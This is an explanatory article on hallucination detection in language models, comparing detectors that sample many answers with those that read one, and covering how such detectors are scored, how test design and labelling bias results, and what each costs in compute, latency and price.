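# Detecting hallucinations by sampling many answers or by reading one: what each achieves for its cost

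## What the two kinds of hallucination detector do

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time, and it writes false statements as fluently as true ones. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. In most studies of short factual questions, the word means an answer that the graders judged incorrect. A hallucination detector is any procedure that scores how likely an answer, or a single claim inside a longer answer, is to be hallucinated. A system can use this score to decide whether to withhold a risky answer or check it against a web search before giving it.

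Newer models still hallucinate. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at its maximum effort setting. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm's description of the test, defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model with that rate and 60 right answers in 100 would therefore give about 24 wrong ones, mixed in with the 60 right ones. Rates vary widely between models, and the lowest on the firm's list is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

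### Asking again, or reading the first answer

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains the basic idea with the question "What is the capital of France?" When asked ten times, a model that has learned the fact keeps answering "Paris", while one that hasn't may give different answers, such as "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin". Even a reader who doesn't know the capital can see from the inconsistent answers that something is wrong. But users normally get only one answer, and "Naples" on its own reads as smoothly as "Paris".

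A sampling-based detector draws extra answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree. The number of extra answers is its sampling budget, N. A single-pass detector checks the one answer the model is already producing for signs of uncertainty.

Both kinds of detector rely on how a model generates text. The model produces one token at a time, each a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. After the question about France, one model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.98, while another might spread its probability over a dozen cities and give none of them more than 0.15.

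A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so ten runs should give the same answer even if the model has never learned the fact. At temperature 1 it draws tokens with the probabilities the model computed. For a temperature T in between, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, for example, two candidates at 0.8 and 0.2 become roughly 0.94 and 0.06. A sampling-based detector needs a temperature above 0, and the exact value affects how much the answers disagree. Kossen and colleagues sampled at 1, whereas Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled at 0.5.

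A sampling detector also has to compare answers by meaning, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three different strings but the same answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group two answers together when each implies the other. They then measure how widely the answers spread across the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy. A cruder measure is self-consistency, the share of samples that agree with the answer being tested. If three of ten samples are "Naples", the self-consistency of that answer is 0.3.

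Token probabilities are the single-pass signal that takes the least extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. A low average probability across the tokens of an answer is a warning that the answer may be hallucinated. Wording affects this signal too, so a low average can reflect doubt about the phrasing rather than the fact. For example, a model may be nearly certain that Paris is the capital of France and still split its probability between starting the answer with "Paris" and starting it with "The".

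A detector can also read a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. An accuracy probe learns its weights from answers that graders have marked right or wrong. A semantic entropy probe learns to predict, from one answer, whether a set of samples would have disagreed. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, run their probes during the same computation that produces the text, with negligible extra computation. A probe needs a model whose internals the operator can read, while sampling works on any model that answers questions.

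A detector can also prompt the model to assess its own answer. Verbalized confidence is a number the model generates, when prompted, for how likely its answer is to be right, and it takes a few extra tokens. A related method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and reads the probability of the token "true". Tan and colleagues use P(True) in this single-pass form. Farquhar and colleagues first add a set of "brainstormed" alternative answers to the prompt, which the model has to generate, so the name P(True) covers both a single-pass detector and a sampling-based one.

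### Scoring a detector

Most papers grade detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one.

| Answer | Grade | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 |
| B | right | 0.6 |
| C | wrong | 0.4 |
| D | right | 0.3 |
| E | right | 0.1 |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. Answer A outranks all three right answers, which gives three correctly ordered pairs. Answer C outranks D and E but falls below B, which gives two more. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. A detector that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. A result below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank right answers as riskier than wrong ones. Only the order of the scores counts, so halving every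 score in the table would not change the AUROC.

Someone who deploys a detector has to pick a threshold above which the system raises an alarm, because an ordering alone doesn't determine which answers to flag. The false-positive rate is the share of right answers that set off the alarm, and recall is the share of wrong answers that do. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate, commonly 10%, measures how many errors the detector catches when at most one right answer in ten may set off the alarm. The table has only three right answers, too few for a 10% rate, but it can show the case of no false alarms. The threshold must then be above 0.6, so the detector catches A but misses C, and recall is one half.

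Detectors with the same AUROC can catch different shares of errors at a fixed false-positive rate. Obeso and colleagues report both measures for detectors that had to pick out false names, dates and similar details in long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Token entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, and a form of semantic entropy adapted to long text both reached an AUROC of 0.71. At a 10% false-positive rate, where a detector wrongly flags one true detail in ten, token entropy caught 30% of the false details and semantic entropy caught 39%. The best probe in the study had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 72% at the same false-positive rate, which Obeso and colleagues consider insufficient for high-stakes use.

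### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Whether sampling can detect an error depends on the kind of error. Farquhar and colleagues call an answer a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given the same prompt sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names KRAS G12D. A common explanation, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, is that training rewards a fluent answer more than an admission of ignorance.

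Other errors are stable across samples. For example, the model may repeat a popular misconception from its training data every time. Agreement among samples measures only how consistent the model's answers are, so the detector cannot distinguish ten identical wrong answers from ten identical right ones. Drawing twenty or a hundred samples does not help, because they all come from the same probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

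If C in the example of five answers above is an error the model repeats every time, its disagreement score drops from 0.4 to 0. C then ranks below all three right answers, only the three pairs with A remain in the correct order, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. By this measure the detector is no better than chance, although it still ranks A highest.

An accuracy probe might detect these errors. Its training labels mark a wrong answer as wrong however often the model repeats it, so the probe can learn to tell repeated wrong answers from repeated right ones if the model's hidden states differ between them. A semantic entropy probe is trained to predict disagreement among sampled answers, so its training labels don't separate an error the model always repeats from a correct answer it always repeats.

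Tan and colleagues tested this directly. They called a wrong temperature-0 answer self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as that answer. They then built one test set whose wrong answers were all self-consistent and another whose wrong answers varied, and ran the same detectors on both, for four models and two collections of questions. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 AUROC on the varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent ones.

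That collapse is largely a product of the design, since the test set includes only errors on which sampling had already found no disagreement. The scores below 0.5 probably arise because some right answers vary a little and so look riskier than the wrong ones. The probes' results are more informative. Accuracy probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on the repeated errors when their training questions came from the same collection as the test, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they came from the other one. The hidden states therefore contain some trace of these errors, but it is fainter than for varying errors, where probes trained on the same collection scored 0.86 to 0.96. Part of that trace may reflect the subject of the question rather than the truth of the answer. Kossen and colleagues suggest that an accuracy probe can pick up on subjects where the model tends to do badly, which helps only as long as the questions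 stay similar. The lower scores on questions from the other collection are consistent with this.

The category can also exclude errors that the model makes almost every time. An error that appears in 95% of samples would appear in all 15 draws only about 46% of the time (0.95 to the 15th power). Plenty of errors must fall between those that vary arbitrarily and those that never change, and sampling still gives a weak signal for these intermediate errors.

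How much this matters depends on how common repeated errors are, and the evidence is mixed. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for a probe trained on correctness. The probe could in principle catch both varying and repeated errors, so they take its lower score as a sign that varying errors were a principal kind. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine models of different sizes, all from 2024, and found that varying errors fell steeply as the models grew, while repeated errors held steady or rose slightly. If that trend has continued, sampling can catch a smaller share of the mistakes in a strong model than in the weaker ones on which researchers developed it. However, repeated errors tend to be specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B,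 an open model from Alibaba, repeated one, so a second model can sometimes reveal errors that the first cannot.

### The price of the extra answers

Kossen and colleagues say that a sampling-based detector usually generates 5 to 10 answers and so increases cost 5 to 10 times, a rough estimate based almost entirely on the number of generations. Farquhar and colleagues used ten. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, call that number "prohibitively expensive in many practical cases". At ten per question, a service that answers a million questions a day would have to generate ten million more answers to check them. The same money might instead pay for a better model or for looking up the facts.

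Comparisons of detectors often leave out inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. The main results of both Tan and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues rank detectors on detection quality alone, even though some need much more compute than others. Using more compute doesn't always improve detection. Farquhar and colleagues' averages favour sampling over a probe, but on short trivia questions with Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.95 from a simple linear probe and 0.81 from semantic entropy. The two studies used different models, questions and training data, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. An operator deciding whether to generate ten answers needs to know how much detection quality each method gives per unit of inference compute.

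## Choosing the answers, labels and statistics for a fair test

Weighing detection quality against cost is of little use until we have checked that the test was fair to both kinds of detector. Fairness depends largely on who wrote the answers, how they were labelled and how many there were.

### Whose answers the detector scores

In a generate-then-judge test, the model answers each question itself, and a person or program marks the answer right or wrong. In a paired-label test, the benchmark (a fixed collection of test items) supplies two answers to each question, one true and one false. The model only reads them, and the detector has to tell them apart.

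The generate-then-judge test is closer to what an operator needs, since a deployed detector has to catch the model's own mistakes. But every model makes different mistakes, so AUROCs aren't directly comparable between models, and a strong model may produce too few wrong answers for a precise measurement. A paired-label test uses the same answers for every model, half of them true and half false, and needs no judge. However, the model would never have written many of the supplied false answers, and these are probably easier to detect than an error to which the model assigned the highest probability.

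Papers that use the same dataset may run different tests on it. *HaluEval* (2023) introduced a widely used collection of 35,000 normal and hallucinated samples. Each item in its question-answering part has a background passage, a question, a right answer and a false one. Paired-label tests give the model both answers. *CHORD* (2026), which proposes a detector that compares several models, uses the same items for a generate-then-judge test. The model gets the passage and the question and writes its own answer, without ever receiving the false one.

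### A comparison that the paired design decided

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared probes with sampling-based detectors on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. All three stored each weight in four bits instead of the usual sixteen, so the experiment fitted on one consumer graphics card. Each of four datasets supplied 400 items, about half true and half false: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions; HaluEval; FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia; and a synthetic set of simple facts such as capitals and chemical symbols.

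The probes read the hidden state at the last token of each supplied answer. The sampling-based detectors drew new continuations from the prompt instead of using the supplied answer. One, EigenScore, used ten samples and measured how widely their hidden states spread. The other two used five samples and measured self-consistency, one by exact wording and one by similarity of meaning.

| Dataset | AUROC of linear probes | AUROC of sampling-based detectors |
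|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.541 |
| HaluEval | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.425–0.527 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.489–0.528 |

Where the two answers share a prompt, no sampling-based detector could have done better than chance, so the table's overwhelming win for the method that reads one answer can't be taken at face value. Suppose a test has two questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the samples disagree a lot on the first question and little on the second. The risk score depends only on the question, so both answers to the first get, say, 0.9 and both answers to the second get 0.2. Of the four pairs of a false and a true answer, one is in the correct order, one is in the wrong order and two are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 2/4, or 0.5.

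The same holds for any number of questions. If a score depends only on the prompt, the false and true answers receive the same list of scores, so a false answer ranks above a true one exactly as often as below it. Drawing fresh samples for each item makes the two lists differ slightly by chance, but they still come from the same distribution, so even a perfect measure of the model's uncertainty would score 0.5 on average. The results look like chance variation. With 200 answers of each kind, roughly 95% of scores would fall between 0.44 and 0.56 by chance, and 33 of the 36 sampling scores are in that range.

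The argument applies less clearly to FEVER. Aiersilan describes every dataset as paired, but FEVER consists of single claims, each labelled as supported or refuted, and a true claim has no false counterpart with the same prompt. If the prompt was a fixed instruction and the claim took the place of the answer, the samples did not depend on the claim, so the expected score is again chance. If the claim was part of the prompt, a sampling score could in principle carry some information, but variation among free continuations mostly reflects how many ways the text could continue, which is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. The lowest of the 36 scores, 0.425, comes from FEVER.

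Aiersilan accepts most of this, attributing the weak sampling results to a "structural mismatch" between the protocol and the information these detectors use. Aiersilan expects the detectors to recover much of their reported accuracy in generate-then-judge tests, but still concludes that probing is "both more effective and less expensive" in this setting. The experiment supports the claim that probing is less expensive, but it can't show that probing is more effective, because the design fixed the sampling result in advance for three of the four datasets.

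The probe scores also need some discounting. By the paper's description, the synthetic set's 78 facts yield 156 different items, but the experiment used 400, so many test items were probably copies of training items. That would make a score of 1.000 easy to reach. The table also reports each probe's score at its best layer out of 29 or 33, and picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. Aiersilan estimates that fixing one layer per model in advance would lower the scores by at most 0.02.

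### When true and false answers differ in style

A probe learns whatever separates the true answers from the false ones in its training data, which may be something other than truth. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the false answers and then selected the most plausible and difficult ones. That selection makes the false content harder to recognise, but the false answers still share ChatGPT's habits of length and phrasing. A probe that learned those habits would do very well on HaluEval but might be useless on a different model's own answers.

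Length alone can distinguish many true answers from false ones. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about company filings, where both answers in a pair shared the same question and source text. The false answers averaged 76.5 words and the true ones 35.0. The shortest false answer had 28 words, while half of the true answers had 25 or fewer. A rule that accepts every answer under 28 words would therefore accept at least half of the true answers and none of the false ones, without using any knowledge of finance.

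One of Aiersilan's other results may have a similar cause. On HaluEval, a detector that measured how widely the model's first layer spread its attention over the text reached an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer works on words that the model has barely processed, so the signal may well be word overlap or answer length. The detector was much weaker on the datasets without a passage.

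A simple control is to train a second classifier on the text alone, using length, word choice and overlap with the source, without the model's hidden states. If this classifier reaches 0.95 and the probe reaches 0.97, the test gives almost no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond style. Another control is to run the same probe on the model's own answers to the same questions. If the score dropped steeply, that would mean it had depended on the supplied text. Aiersilan's experiment does not test probes on the model's own free-form answers or on datasets they weren't trained on, and the paper lists both as limitations.

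Length can be a real sign of error, though. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong answers written by models themselves also tend to be longer. For Mistral-7B, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.693 over three datasets, compared with 0.635 for perplexity, a score based on average token probability. Semantic entropy, with ten samples per question, reached 0.732. An operator can legitimately use length to detect errors if the model's own wrong answers tend to be longer. Measuring length takes almost no compute, so every comparison should include it as a baseline, and a detector that cannot beat it does not justify extra compute.

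### How answers get their labels

A generate-then-judge test avoids borrowed answers, but it requires marking the answers the model writes. The oldest automatic method counts shared words. ROUGE-L, first developed for grading summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The usual score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Papers count an answer as right if it scores above a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

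Labelling answers by their word-overlap F1 with the reference mislabels some ordinary answers. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", recall is 1 but precision is 1/6, so F1 is 0.29. At a threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "1 May 1931" and the model writes "1 May 1932", two of the three words match, so F1 is 0.67 and the wrong date counts as correct.

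Janiak and colleagues measured what such errors do to the ranking of detectors. They scored the same answers with ROUGE-L and with a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with the reference by meaning. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google:

| Detector | Kind | ROUGE-L labels | Model-judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | single-pass | 0.852 | 0.584 |
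| EigenScore | sampling-based | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | sampling-based | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Perplexity beats semantic entropy under ROUGE-L labels with a fraction of the computation, but it is barely better than guessing under the judge's labels. The paper reports this fall as 45.9% by dividing the drop of 0.268 by the lower score; dividing by the original score gives 31%. The ranking did not reverse for Llama-3.1-8B, where both detectors' averages over three datasets moved by only about 0.01 and semantic entropy stayed ahead. However, adding five worked examples to the prompt put perplexity slightly ahead under the judge's labels, 0.784 to 0.773, so the prompt can also change the ranking.

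Model judges make mistakes too, but they seem to make fewer than ROUGE-L. Janiak and colleagues had people check 200 answers, and agreement with the human labels was 0.723 for the model judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods conflicted, so the gap on ordinary answers must be smaller. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, collected four human ratings for each of 450 randomly chosen answers and also found that model judges agreed best with people.

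Both kinds of automatic marking need a reference answer, which long free-form text doesn't have. Obeso and colleagues instead had a language model label each name, date or similar detail by searching the web for evidence. The accuracy of these labels is limited by what the search finds.

Human labels can be wrong too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had two people recheck summaries on which Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini disagreed with the original human labels. They often sided with the models, and agreement between the two reviewers ranged from 83% to 87%. The design favours the models, because the reviewers saw the models' reasoning and rechecked only disagreements, so agreement with the models could rise but not fall. Still, the study suggests that a single round of human labelling leaves a fair number of errors in a benchmark.

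A test also needs a rule for scoring refusals. Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations, which puts sampling methods at a disadvantage. If a model declines a question every time, its samples are consistent, so semantic entropy rates the refusal as safe, and this counts as an error.

### Label errors that favour one detector

Random label errors do limited harm because they lower detectors' scores without changing their order. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each label is flipped with probability p, an AUROC of A becomes A(1 − 2p) + p. The formula is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. If one label in ten is wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to score 0.74, and one at 0.70 appears to score 0.66.

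Labeling errors that correlate with a detector's scores can make it look better or worse than it is. In the earlier example of five answers, A and C were wrong, the AUROC was 0.83, and B was a right answer with a fairly high risk score of 0.6. Suppose ROUGE-L marks B wrong because it is long-winded. A, B and C now count as wrong, all three have higher risk scores than D and E, and the AUROC rises to 1, a perfect score. If the error had instead been on E, the right answer with the lowest risk score, the AUROC would have fallen to 0.5, no better than chance.

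Santilli and colleagues proved that any bias a detector shares with the labelling method distorts AUROC in this way, and they traced one such bias to answer length. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, and several detectors give long answers higher risk scores. Some detectors do this by construction, because they use the probability of the whole answer, which is a product of numbers below 1 and so shrinks with every token. In a comparison across eight detectors, four models and four datasets, answer length looked competitive as a detector under word-overlap labels but came last under labels from model judges.

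That last result seems to conflict with Janiak and colleagues' finding that length scored respectably with a model judge. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves little room for length to vary, while Janiak and colleagues report that their models often ignored instructions to be brief.

Model judges can introduce their own biases. Santilli and colleagues warn that if one model serves both as judge and as part of the detector, its mistakes in the two roles will probably coincide and inflate the detector's score. This is a particular risk for verbalized confidence, because a model that has learned a falsehood may report high confidence in it and then mark it correct.

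Accuracy probes learn from labels, which can give them an unfair advantage over sampling-based detectors. If the same judge labels the training and test answers, a probe can learn that judge's labelling patterns, including its mistakes, and score higher for predicting them. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on a model judge's labels and another on ROUGE-L labels. Probes were among the detectors whose relative performance shifted most when the labelling method changed. An experimenter can guard against this by training the probe on one judge's labels and testing it on another judge's labels or on human labels.

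The choice of labels also allows cherry-picking. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 scores, using the average over several model judges as the reference. By that standard, perplexity and semantic entropy each finished in the top three in 12.5% of the question-answering tests. With the labelling method that most favoured each score, the share rose to 44.4% for perplexity and 33.3% for semantic entropy. They recommend computing the AUROC separately under several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC could reach 0.04. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

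They also suggest tasks that a program can mark exactly, such as coding problems with automatic tests. These tasks need no judge, but a bug in code may have little in common with a factual error such as a wrong date.

### How many answers a test needs

Even with perfect labels, an AUROC from a finite test is an estimate. The Hanley–McNeil formula is a standard approximation for its standard error, the typical size of the error due to which answers happened to be in the test. For m wrong answers, n right ones and an AUROC of A:

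SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (mn)

For an AUROC of 0.80 and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it gives:

| Answers per class | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.70–0.90 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.74–0.86 |
| 200 | 0.022 | 0.76–0.84 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.77–0.83 |

The standard error depends mostly on the size of the rarer class. A test with 50 wrong and 950 right answers has the same total as the last row of the table, but a larger standard error of 0.038. Strong models make few errors on easy questions, so an experimenter may need thousands of questions to collect a few hundred errors.

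Aiersilan tested each probe on 80 items, about 40 per class. At that sample size, an AUROC of 0.914 has a standard error of about 0.033, so 80 items are too few to show whether Llama's probe on TruthfulQA (0.914) is better than Mistral's (0.904). The gap between probes and sampling is at least 0.367 in every case, which is far too large to be due to chance.

The calculation is slightly different for comparing two detectors, because both usually score the same answers. A sample with many hard cases tends to lower both scores, so part of the error cancels in the difference. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.014 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.020, which would make a convincing lead of 0.03 look doubtful.

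The paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the difference between two detectors' AUROCs without assuming a value for their correlation. From a test of 1,000 questions, it draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each question keeps its label and both detectors' scores. The bootstrap computes both AUROCs on this new set, records the difference, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the confidence interval, and if it excludes zero, the lead is unlikely to be luck. Where a question contributes more than one answer, as in a paired-label test, the bootstrap should draw whole questions, since answers to the same question aren't independent.

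An ordinary bootstrap holds the labels and the trained probe fixed, so its interval leaves out error from either. Retraining the probe on different random splits shows how much its score depends on the training set. To account for label error, each bootstrap round can pick one of several judges at random and use that judge's labels for both detectors. With 500 answers per class, the choice of questions contributes an error of about 0.014, while a single judge can contribute up to 0.04. At that size, paying for a few more judges will often improve the comparison more than paying for more questions.

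## Counting what a detector costs

A detector that draws ten extra answers runs the model eleven times, but the runs can differ in how much compute they use. The ten extra answers can add from less than half to nearly ten times the compute of the first, depending on the lengths of the prompt and answers and on how the software handles the prompt. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, assume that every run uses the same amount when they put a detector that reads one answer at "roughly 1/11 of the generation cost" of sampling.

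### Reading the prompt and writing the answers

Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each one an addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a standard approximation of 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, since each parameter, or learned weight, is used in one multiplication and one addition for each token. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion FLOPs per token, whether the token is in the prompt or the answer.

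This approximation is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For mixture-of-experts models, only the parameters used on each token count. The approximation also leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention adds 2 × (number of layers) × (tokens so far) × (width of the hidden state) FLOPs per token. For a model with 32 layers and a hidden-state width of 4,096, this adds about 3% at 2,050 tokens and would double the compute per token at around 61,000. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also includes a term for scoring every entry in the vocabulary, which matters mainly for small models.

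The table gives the compute, in trillions of FLOPs, for two cases with an 8-billion-parameter model. A 500-token prompt with a 20-token answer resembles a question about a retrieved passage, while a 50-token prompt with a 2,000-token answer resembles a request for an essay.

| Step | 500-token prompt, 20-token answers | 50-token prompt, 2,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt once | 8.0 | 0.8 |
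| Writing one answer | 0.32 | 32 |
| Writing ten extra answers | 3.2 | 320 |
| Reading the prompt ten more times | 80 | 8 |
| Total for one answer | 8.3 | 32.8 |
| Total for eleven answers, separate prompts | 91.5 | 360.8 |
| Total for eleven answers, shared prompt | 11.5 | 352.8 |

If the model reads the prompt again for every answer, eleven answers take 11 times as much computation as one, for both the passage question and the essay. But the computation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the results for the prompt are the same for all eleven answers. Serving software can compute these results once, keep them in memory and continue every answer from there. Eleven answers then take about 1.4 times as much computation as one for the passage question, but still about 10.8 times as much for the essay.

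In general, if the prompt has P tokens and each answer has A, then N extra answers with a shared prompt multiply the cost by

1 + N × A / (P + A)

Kossen and colleagues' estimate of a 5- to 10-fold increase therefore fits long answers better than the short ones in their own experiments, which averaged about 15 characters and followed a prompt with worked examples. If such an answer is 4 tokens long and the prompt 200, ten extra answers with a shared prompt add only about 20% to the computation. Gabriel and Wang's figure of 1/11 also fits long answers better than their own, because they instruct the model to answer in as few words as possible. With a 50-token prompt and 5-token answers, sampling would take about 1.9 times as much computation as generating one answer, so reading a single answer would save about half.

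### Comparing the answers, and other additions

To group answers by meaning for semantic entropy, researchers usually use a smaller entailment model to check whether the two answers in each pair imply each other. Ten answers make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and checking both directions takes up to 90 calls. The usual program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, so ten answers with the same meaning need just 9 pairs. Grouping therefore takes the most calls when every answer has a different meaning, which is when the model that wrote them is least certain.

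For short answers, Kossen and colleagues used an entailment model called DeBERTa-large, which has about 400 million parameters. Two 20-token answers plus a few separator tokens make about 45 tokens, so 90 calls take about 3.2 trillion FLOPs. That is as much as writing the ten extra answers, and it raises the total compute for the passage question from 1.4 to about 1.8 times that of one answer. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) caps pairs at 100 tokens in some of its experiments, and 90 calls of that length would take 7.2 trillion FLOPs.

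The share of compute spent comparing answers depends more on the size of the entailment model than on the length of the answers, since longer answers also take more compute to write. If all N answers differ, comparing them takes about 2(N − 1) × (size of the entailment model) / (size of the main model) times as much compute as writing them. For ten answers and DeBERTa-large, this ratio is 0.9 with an 8-billion-parameter main model and 0.1 with a 70-billion-parameter one. If the entailment model is as large as the main model, the ratio is 18. For long answers, Kossen and colleagues replaced DeBERTa with GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, so counting only the generated answers could badly understate the compute used.

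A method that needs less compute is to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how close the embeddings are. This takes one model call per answer, and comparing each pair then takes only a little arithmetic (*HEDGE*, 2025). With an embedding model the size of DeBERTa-large, ten 20-token answers would take about 0.16 trillion FLOPs, a twentieth of what the entailment calls take. *SINdex* (2025) timed both methods with increasing numbers of answers and found that embeddings scaled much better.

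Detectors that read only one answer can also need a lot of compute. The detector in *Grounding Probes* (2026) passes the answer through a separate "observer" model and reads that model's hidden states. A 14-billion-parameter observer would need 14.6 trillion FLOPs to read the 500-token prompt and its 20-token answer, more than twice the 6.4 trillion needed to draw ten extra answers with a shared prompt and compare them.

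Verbalized confidence can also take more compute than it appears to. Asking for a confidence number in the same conversation adds a few dozen tokens. But a new request that repeats the prompt and answer makes the model reread at least 520 tokens, which takes more compute than writing ten 20-token answers.

A linear probe on the model's own hidden states adds almost no compute. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it does 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,000 FLOPs. The 8-billion-parameter model uses two million times as many to process a single token.

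### Why FLOPs, delay and price disagree

FLOPs measure the amount of arithmetic, but a user notices latency, the time until the result arrives. An operator also cares about throughput, the number of requests the hardware can finish per second, and about the price of each request. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Much of the discrepancy comes from memory. To write one token, a GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models) has to read all the model's parameters from its memory. It can use the same reading to write one token of many different answers. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a dense model on one GPU with short texts:

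time per token = the larger of (size of the parameters in bytes / memory speed) and (2 × number of parameters × b / arithmetic speed)

Here b is the number of answers the GPU is writing at once. Nvidia's H100 GPU can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second and perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second. The 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 billion bytes at 16 bits per parameter, so reading it takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. The GPU could therefore write about 300 answers at once before the arithmetic took longer than the reading.

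A prompt takes less time per token because the model can process all its tokens together. At these speeds, the 500-token prompt takes about 8 milliseconds, while the 20-token answer takes 96. The prompt therefore accounts for 96% of the FLOPs but only 8% of the time. The next table shows the effect on the passage question when the GPU has no other work. Both columns are multiples of the figure for a single answer, and neither includes the comparison of meanings.

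| How the ten extra answers are drawn | FLOPs | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| One after another, separate prompts | 11 | 11 |
| One after another, shared prompt | 1.4 | 10.2 |
| In parallel, separate prompts | 11 | 1.8 |
| In parallel, shared prompt | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The two middle rows rank in opposite order on the two measures. These are ideal figures, and real software is slower. The parallel answers also differ in length, and the detector has to wait for the longest.

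On a busy server, extra answers compete with other users' requests. If ten users are waiting and each gets ten extra samples, the server writes 110 answers at once. That is below the threshold of 300, so the time per token doesn't change. With 100 users it would write 1,100 answers, and the time per token would rise from 4.8 to 17.6 milliseconds, making both latency and throughput while writing 3.7 times worse. Running a large model across many GPUs at the lowest possible latency also raises the cost per token, to about three times the minimum in Erdil's simplified model.

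Customers who use a model through an API, a paid connection to a provider's servers, usually pay by the token, and pay more for output than for input. If the prices are $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, one answer to the passage question costs 0.058 cents. Eleven separate requests cost 11 times as much, even if the provider's software processes the shared prompt only once. If the API returns eleven answers to one request and charges for the prompt once, they cost 2.4 times as much as one answer, while generating them takes 1.4 times the FLOPs. Few APIs give access to the hidden states that a probe needs.

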